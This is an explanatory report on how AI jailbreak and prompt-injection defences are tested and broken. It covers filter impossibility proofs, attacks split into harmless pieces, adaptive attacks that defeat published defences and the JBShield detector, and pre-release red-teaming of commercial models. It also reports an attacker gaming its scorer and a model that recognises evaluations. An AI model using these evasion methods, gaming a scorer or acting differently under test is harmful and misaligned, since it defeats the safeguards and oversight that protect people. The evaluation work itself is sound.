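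Other researchers try to certify how a classifier labels a whole region of its internal representation. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the places where harmful requests appear in that representation, then calculated how much of the fitted region the classifier would label correctly. At the threshold that performed best, the certified share was 90% for a classifier built on GPT-2 and 55% for one built on BERT, another older language model. A stricter threshold raised these to 98% and 100%. Even the 100% covers only the fitted region, and an attacker may write a harmful request that falls outside it.

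It is easier to prove that a model is dangerous than to prove that it is safe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched the tree of possible answers to a single fixed prompt and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones they found. If the judge labels answers correctly, this total is a certain lower bound on the true probability of harm. An upper bound from sampling holds only at a stated level of confidence. A different prompt needs a new calculation.

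### Proofs that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can catch every harmful request. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a mathematical problem that its creator can solve quickly but that takes everyone else a long, fixed amount of computation. Here, solvers have to square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The creator has a shortcut because they know the two prime factors of n.

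The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides both the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and complies. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

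The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The second assumption is realistic, since a filter as expensive as the model would double the cost of every request. The most restrictive condition is the model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, and they have not shown that an attacker could exploit any model now on sale this way. They defend such constructions by pointing to a weakness in Ethereum contracts that seemed only theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

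The theorem also concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not directly apply to a probe like Claude Fable 5's. A separate output filter can still check the answer to a disguised question. If the model decrypts a request for ransomware and writes the program in plain code, the filter can block it.

Another theorem by Ball and colleagues about output filters concerns answers whose harm is hard to detect, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, they agree that output filters are trivial to build. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) spells out this easier case. If a judge correctly labels every answer, and the system replaces each harmful one with a fixed safe reply, then no prompt can produce a harmful answer, so all the difficulty lies in building such a judge.

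The same work shows why certifying the absence of leaks is hard in general. Anyone can confirm that a prompt causes a leak by running it. But deciding whether a given list contains a defence that is safe against every prompt is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, so some systems may still be easy to certify.

Two other results rest on different assumptions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Such a defence can't remove every failure if it leaves useful prompts intact and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar after rewriting. This result doesn't apply to a classifier that blocks prompts outright, because at its threshold a tiny change in the prompt turns an answer into a refusal. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that judging the meaning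 of an output can be undecidable, so no program could give the right verdict in every case. A program could still be right in most cases, just as spam filters stop most spam despite facing a similar problem.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that such systems "can never be completely safe". That claim rules out only complete safety. None of these theorems gives the number of holes in an existing system or the effort needed to find one.

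### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

An attacker can also divide a forbidden task into pieces that are each acceptable. A better classifier for single requests would not help, because ordinary programmers ask for the same pieces every day. The harm comes from combining the pieces, which the attacker can do elsewhere.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a service could stop this by looking at many requests together. It can if it knows which requests come from the same attacker, because it then only has to block the last missing piece. They therefore studied attackers who use several accounts that the service cannot connect. They built 91 hacking-related programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked to do the whole task, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of functionality.

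The first case is an ideal defender who recognises exactly what each request provides but cannot tell an attacker from an ordinary user. To stop every task, this defender has to block about 17.5% of innocent requests. Blocking fewer lets proportionally more attacks through. The defender does much better if ordinary users return under familiar accounts while the attacker uses new ones, because it can then be strict with new accounts.

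Retries undo much of this advantage. Suppose a task needs five pieces and the service lets each through half the time. An attacker with one try per piece completes the task 3% of the time, but one with five tries per piece completes it 85% of the time. The attacker also learns something from each refusal about what gets through, while the service gets no feedback on whether it blocked the right person. In one experiment, an automated attacker that learned only from whether the service had allowed or blocked its requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

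Sun and colleagues then tested ten defensive policies, allowing them to block at most 1% of the innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

The 99% figure does not apply to harmful tasks in general. The researchers chose tasks that could be divided, and they excluded 229 of the 491 candidates because the pieces did not work or did not fit together. Their attacker also used a capable model of its own to plan the work and assemble the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting hacking questions gave only a modest gain over asking them directly, though the gain was larger for biology questions. Tasks that depend on practical skill or scarce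 materials may also be harder to complete from written answers, however many an attacker collects.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that they never needed a perfect filter. Anyone with enough time can solve the time-lock puzzle, but it is useful because solving it takes so long. Similarly, a safeguard with known holes can still have an effort margin if finding a hole takes more effort than the attacker will put in.

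Developers can raise that cost without improving the classifier. An attack that succeeds 0.3% of the time and costs 10 cents per attempt takes 333 attempts on average, or about $33. If the developer bans an account after 20 failed attempts and a replacement costs $50, the attacker also needs about 17 accounts, and the expected cost rises to nearly $900. Sun and colleagues likewise suggest charging for new identities or linking them more reliably. Their impossibility result depends on attackers being able to retry, so a real cost for each retry changes the conclusion.

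This reply is sound in principle, but a developer still has to show that the cost is high enough, and a red team's failure doesn't establish a minimum cost. FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, applies only to FAR.AI's own method. Attackers can also share the cost of discovery. If one person spends $50,000 on a jailbreak and 1,000 others copy it before the developer responds, the average cost is about $50 per person.

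A failed campaign is more informative if the red team has shown that it can break weak safeguards. Kaur describes a procedure that would defeat weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the safeguards are strong by nine. If the procedure would defeat strong safeguards 85% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though the procedure would still defeat weak ones 90% of the time.

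Testers can measure the first of these rates by running the same procedure on a system with a known weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the result. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a campaign failed because the safeguards were strong or because the red team was weak.

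## Laboratory experiments with attackers who adapt

Researchers can check whether a test with a fixed set of known attacks was too weak by repeating it with an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises each attempt after seeing the last result. If the success rate rises from 2% to 96%, the first test greatly underestimated how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. The 2% still indicates how well the defence stops people who copy old attacks from the internet.

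Most of these experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The methods overlap a great deal, but some defences help against only one of the two.

### A rule from image recognition

The practice began with image classifiers, which mislabel pictures after tiny, well-chosen changes. Researchers published many defences against such changes. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got around several of them in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security". Image attacks usually use the gradient to find the pixel changes that most increase the classifier's error. Some defences only obscured the gradient, so the standard attacks failed even though changes that would fool the classifier still existed.

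Florian Tramèr and colleagues followed in 2020 with a study of adaptive attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits them with establishing the rule that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. Cryptographers have likewise assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how the system works.

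The rule was easy to follow for images, because a short program could break most defences better than any person could. Text is harder to attack automatically. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models therefore resorted to lists of old attacks, or to generic automated attacks with small budgets.

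### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction found by automated search. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instruction to take them probably came from the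 material it read.

The researchers used four classes of attacker, and each one proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the best attempts and revised them:

- A gradient method, which they used only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and learned from its scores.
- Automated search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
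- More than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy.

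The table shows the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
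| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested with it on that model would have received a perfect score. The adaptive rates ranged from 47% to 81%, but small differences between them mean little because the researchers ran only one search per scenario and results varied a lot between runs.

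PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the attacker still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. The detector also blocked so much useful work that the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%, which means its classifier margin is very wide.

Each successful attack took an automated attacker minutes, or hours at most. If each had taken weeks of work, a defence could still be worth having even if 90% of attacks succeeded. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The true effort may be even lower, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could be broken at all and did not look for the attack that took the least effort.

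The search attack had access to each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. But hiding information may not help defenders much. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full information.

Other experiments have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The gap depends on the model, the defence and the attacker's skill, so testers cannot correct a fixed-attack score by adding a standard amount.

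### Human competitors and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 queries.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A few red-teamers hired by a company would therefore probably not match the 100% that a large crowd achieved.

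Most individual human attempts failed. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. A developer who reported that figure would make the defence look strong, although participants in the competition had broken it.

Automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring program. In the test of StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a chosen phrase. It learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, but this proved nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. A developer who skips that check can overestimate or underestimate the danger.

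### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield detects jailbreaks by reading a model's internal activity. It looks for one signal associated with harmful content and another associated with jailbreaks, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for their own adaptive attack against it. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the designers gave few details of that attack and released no code for it.

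An attacker with access to a model's internals can pursue two aims at once. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes the general method. The attacker searches for a prompt that minimises the sum

L(attack) + λ × L(evasion),

where the first term is small when the model is likely to comply, the second is small when the detector sees nothing suspicious, and λ sets the balance between them. Attacks of this kind pushed the share of jailbreaks that existing detectors caught close to zero.

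Derya and Sunar tested the two aims separately on the open model Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests. An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse succeeded 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. An attack that only reduced the harmful-content signal succeeded 50% of the time, and combining the two raised the rate to 53.4%. Against the full version of JBShield, which also adjusts the model's internal activity to encourage a refusal, the combined attack succeeded 30.7% of the time.

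These percentages leave out requests for which the attack failed to produce a candidate prompt. The 50% and the 53.4% both represent 47 successes out of the full 100 requests, so by that measure the combined attack did no better than the simpler one. The main finding holds under either count. The jailbreak signal stayed strong in every prompt from the combined attack, but JBShield raised an alarm only when it detected both signals, so the attacker only had to weaken one.

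The researchers then built a replacement detector that takes 15 measurements across three layers of the model and the last five tokens of the prompt. It flags a prompt when the measurements resemble neither those of an ordinary harmless request nor those of an ordinary harmful one. At a setting meant to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged all 164 prompts from the earlier attack.

That was a fixed test, so they attacked the replacement again with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps on average. With only 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%. Most attempts also reached the limit of 600 steps. More steps might not have helped much, because the successful attempts finished after 181 steps on average. Derya and Sunar attribute the failures to a conflict between the attacker's aims,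 since suppressing refusal makes the internal pattern look less like that of a harmless request.

But the attacker doesn't have to use this method. The replacement missed 21 of 50 prompts from PAIR, an older technique in which a language model writes natural-sounding jailbreaks. The original JBShield missed fewer. An attacker would choose whichever method took less effort, so the thirteenfold increase does not measure the effort margin of the whole system. The replacement's designers also ran the attacks themselves, on a single model.

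### Rules enforced outside the model

Databases used to be vulnerable to an attack much like prompt injection, in which a visitor typed commands into a form and the database ran them. Engineers solved this by setting the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text. Some researchers now want to protect AI agents in a similar way, using ordinary program code to block any action that a list of rules doesn't allow, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to take it.

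*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence of this type called Progent. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. The researchers then disguised the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the language model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time.

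The study is small, with eight user tasks in each of three simulated workplaces, repeated three times, using one 7-billion-parameter model and one hand-written adaptive attack. In one workplace no attack succeeded, even without Progent. Without that workplace, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their disguise also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instruction, so the low figure may be due to a weak attack. They work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

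Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried more than 20,000 times, across nine set-ups, to extract secrets hidden in the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, adapted versions of Progent and a related design did not measurably improve security for agents that type commands directly into a computer. Those results apply only to the adapted versions, but they show that security depends heavily on where the checks are placed.

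*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test the most rigid designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left them out because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The twelve broken defences therefore do not represent all the defences available.

These successes carry over poorly to the misuse of a public chatbot. Progent can compare an agent's actions with what a trusted user asked for, but when someone seeks help with a weapon, the user is the attacker. The harmful output is also often an explanation, which rules about actions don't block. Filtering dangerous advice is harder than filtering known secrets because the advice can take many different forms.

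### Stronger attackers against the same target

The results so far depend on the attackers available at the time of testing. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied what happens as attackers improve. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used up to four jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

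More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets usually resisted better. The success rate depended mostly on the gap between the two. Let a and t be the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, written as fractions. The capability gap is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)).

If S is the share of requests that the attacker unlocks, the middle of the fitted curves is

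log(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker that matches its target has δ = 0 and a predicted success rate of about 31%. Suppose both score 62% on the exam, and someone then releases an open model that scores 80%. The formula predicts that this new attacker will unlock about 68% of the requests, although the target and its safeguards haven't changed. If the target instead scores 80% and the attacker 62%, the predicted rate is about 9%.

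This means an effort margin can become outdated. A red team using today's best attacker may find that a jailbreak takes months, but that is weak evidence of how long one would take with next year's attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model appears.

The formula describes a trend, and exam scores are only a rough measure of skill at attack or defence. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, so developers can make a model more resistant than the formula predicts. Three of the four were Llama 2 models, a family known for refusing harmless requests too often. New attack methods also shift the trend. The study did not test attackers trained specifically for the task.

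Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers would lose their advantage as models improved. They represented a human by an exam score of 89.8%, which leaves out much of what makes people good at red-teaming, such as applying a trick from one problem to another. More recent results partly fit the forecast. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injections from a large human competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. But these attacks were reused from the competition, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do if they could adapt to the new models.

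Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an automated attacker from 16 copies of a model, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. An attack succeeded if the target carried out an unrelated but usually harmless action in exactly the right form. When three older Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

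An attacker that can reuse what worked before can be even stronger. Gemini 4 Argon attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios. It succeeded in 65 within 150 attempts when it started each scenario with no record of earlier successes, and in 95 when it could add each success to a shared list of strategies. Tests that start every scenario afresh can therefore understate what one persistent attacker would achieve.

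### Bans, monitoring and retraining

Most of these experiments test one defence at a time, often on an open model, and let the attacker fail hundreds of times without consequence. A commercial service could notice the failures and ban the account. If each failed attempt had a 1% chance of triggering a ban, an attacker would still have the account after 14 failures about 87% of the time, after 100 failures 37% of the time, and after 800 failures almost never. Bans would stop the long searches, but attackers broke many of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* within a few dozen queries.

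An attacker can also refine an attack on one model before using it on another, whose operator would not see the failed attempts made during refinement. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built web pages with misleading pop-ups that led an agent to download a file, enter a password or grant a permission. They refined the pages against one open model, with at most ten rounds per page, then tested pages that had worked, unchanged, on two other models with the same defences. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%.

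Few of the experiments let defenders adapt too. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 91.5% to zero against agents that see only screenshots, and from 87.0% to zero against agents that also read the page's code. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the others. The starting success rates are for fixed attack pages, so the zeros appear to come from a fixed test as well. An attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might do better.

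Combining several layers of protection might help more than improving any one of them. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against combined detectors, but they did not add bans or human review. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model for their main experiments, but left them on in one smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Attacks on that model had succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios without the outer protections, and succeeded in 6 of 80 with them. The smaller test also used different tasks, a weaker attacker and only 25 queries per scenario, so the difference can't be credited to the outer protections. Only tests of complete commercial systems can measure what those protections add.

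## Tests before release and what they cost

Before a release, the developer's staff, private firms and government testers attack the complete commercial system. Some teams found a universal jailbreak within hours, while others found none in thousands of hours. The testers had different levels of access, attacked different systems and sometimes meant different things by "universal".

### The 2025 bounty and the trend in expert hours

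Anthropic tested its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, now the minimum standard in its policy, in two public contests. In the first, it invited outsiders to attack a prototype, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more permissive version.

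In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack that version in a demonstration with eight levels. About 340 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000.

The second contest does not refute the first, because the two systems were different. Anthropic had given up part of the prototype's extremely wide classifier margin to make the product usable. Once a developer changes the safeguards, hours of testing on the old version provide little evidence about the new one. Anyone who had relied on the 3,000 clean hours to judge the new version would have been too confident.

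The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compared how long experts took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

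That increase is substantial, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and seven hours is less than one working day. Expert hours are also hard to compare over time because red-teamers now use AI models to write and revise attacks, so a tester can get more done in an hour in late 2026 than in early 2025. If the hours needed stayed the same over that period, the safeguards would have improved.

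### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI responded with a fix, but the model went on sale without AISI being able to verify the final version.

OpenAI tested its next model far more heavily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three separate campaigns, all looking mainly for universal jailbreaks.

In the first, OpenAI searched automatically for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 "A100e" GPU hours. This unit converts work done on different chips into hours on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A thousand A100s would need about 29 days to do that much work. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take the model hundreds of steps.

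Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker, but this one had little effect on capability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, so the safeguards prevented almost nine in ten of its successes. After OpenAI strengthened the system, the same attack did not succeed on any task.

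The drop from 10% to 0% was measured on one attack. OpenAI already knew that attack when it designed its fixes, so the second run was a static test, and a new search against the repaired system could find another attack that works. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model and aims to make them take "considerable time and effort" to discover.

In the second campaign, four private red-teaming organisations got access on June 3, 2026, and tested for more than a month. OpenAI gave them live feedback on the classifiers' verdicts and let them read the reasoning of the model that makes the final decision to block, neither of which an ordinary attacker would see. The teams counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced forbidden output on "multiple examples", a looser cut-off than FAR.AI's three quarters. OpenAI then tried the promising jailbreaks on longer hacking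 tasks. It reports that it mitigated all the findings before launch.

AISI ran the third campaign over several rounds, with similar access and the exact wording of the safeguard policy. OpenAI improved the system after each round. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

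Of the three results, AISI's is the most informative about the effort margin. A few experts with inside information repeatedly found working attacks in far less time than the large GPU search used. The size of a search measures only how hard the developer looked with one set of tools, though developers sometimes cite it as a measure of how strong the safeguards are.

A fixed test of the monitoring system supports the same conclusion. The monitor caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples, which included borderline requests and did not represent typical traffic. Still, it missed about one hacking case in five even though no attacker was adapting to it, which leaves those cases to the model's own refusals and the account-level checks.

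OpenAI says it worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort "increases exponentially". That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. With a 90% chance of success at each of 50 turns, an attacker would get through all 50 without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry the failed turn needs only about 56 attempts on average, and the effort grows in proportion to the number of turns. To make it grow faster, the system has to end the session or ban the account after a failure, so the argument depends on monitoring as much as on resistance to jailbreaks.

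### Fable 5

The published result for Fable 5 is better. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though AISI found less general ones in its first days of access.

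Anthropic also concluded from the tests that Fable 5's safeguards were "substantially more effective" than those of any model deployed before it. The tests support that conclusion only if the same testers attacked the older models about as hard, and the statement gives no figures for such a comparison. The total of "thousands of hours" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many were spent testing the final version, or how much of the work was skilled.

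The results do not prove that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6. AISI had extensive inside access to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI describes in detail, but Anthropic doesn't say in its statement what its testers could see. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either model using its standardised test, which shows how much the outcome can depend on the tester.

Outsiders could also test Fable 5 once it was on sale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), dated six days after the launch, used four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all the static ones, which only disguised the wording of a request. Most of the successes came from attacks that kept adapting. A pre-release test made up mostly of static attacks would therefore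 have overstated Fable 5's resistance.

### The models released since

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards. According to the system card, it replayed jailbreaks from earlier campaigns to check that they still failed, and ran new automated searches with its latest attackers. It found Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 2026, and some of the improvement was lost. In the system card, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both new models. It then adjusted the threshold at which the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credited the company for reporting the regressions plainly and judged that the adjustment partly mitigated them. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being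 evaluated. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker, which would inflate its measured refusal rate. Separate classifiers are less exposed to this problem.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a weakness found before release. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several versions of the model on October 26, including one with its biology classifiers switched off so that testers could see what the model itself would refuse. On a benchmark in which an agent tries to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, that version refused only 2.1% of requests. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.

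SecureBio reported the problem and had received updated versions from OpenAI by November 6. With the classifiers off, the new version refused 100% of the requests in the same benchmark. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, and OpenAI released the model four days after that.

With its classifiers on, the complete system had refused every request all along, so a customer with ordinary access could not have discovered that one layer was missing. That layer would have mattered if an attacker got past the classifiers, or when OpenAI switched them off for vetted users. However, the new 100% score came from repeating a known benchmark, so it is little evidence of how well the repaired refusals would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

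Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5 twice. It chose a wider classifier margin for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the "critical" level of severity. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between a public version and one for vetted organisations.

The table compares the main campaigns.

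| System | Testers and access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | 183 invited outsiders | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demonstration | About 340 members of the public | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six expert hours | Universal jailbreak; final fix not verified |
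| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Best attack fell from 10% to 0% after fixes |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private teams, grey-box | Over a month | OpenAI mitigated all findings |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI, grey-box | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal hacking jailbreaks in every round |
| Fable 5 | Governments, private firms and staff | Thousands of hours | No universal jailbreak |
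| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | SecureBio, some safeguards switched off | 18 days | Refusals by the model alone rose from 2.1% to 100% after a fix |

In December 2026, AISI also published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which measured how well OpenAI's newest models can hack. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards for these tests, so the results are relevant to how much protection the models need but don't measure how well the safeguards work.

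### Inside access against the number of attackers

Developers often argue that tests like AISI's are conservative because the testers have advantages that criminals lack. For a 2025 test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy guidance and versions of the model with some protections removed. AISI could also have individual layers switched off to study the others. If experts need six hours with this help, a criminal who sees only refusals should need longer.

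Attackers without inside access very plausibly need longer, but nobody has published how much longer. A developer could measure this by giving two equally skilled teams the same target, one with inside access and one without, and comparing their times. Most of Nasr and colleagues' attacks on the MELON defence succeeded even when the attackers had no information about the defence, which suggests that secrecy does not always help much.

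Critics of short campaigns reply that attackers far outnumber testers. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it has 200 million users and one in 100,000 spends five hours trying to break it, that makes 2,000 people and 10,000 hours, which may exceed the "thousands of hours" of testing. These people can also share what they learn, and only one of them has to succeed. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants together broke every scenario, but no single person broke them all.

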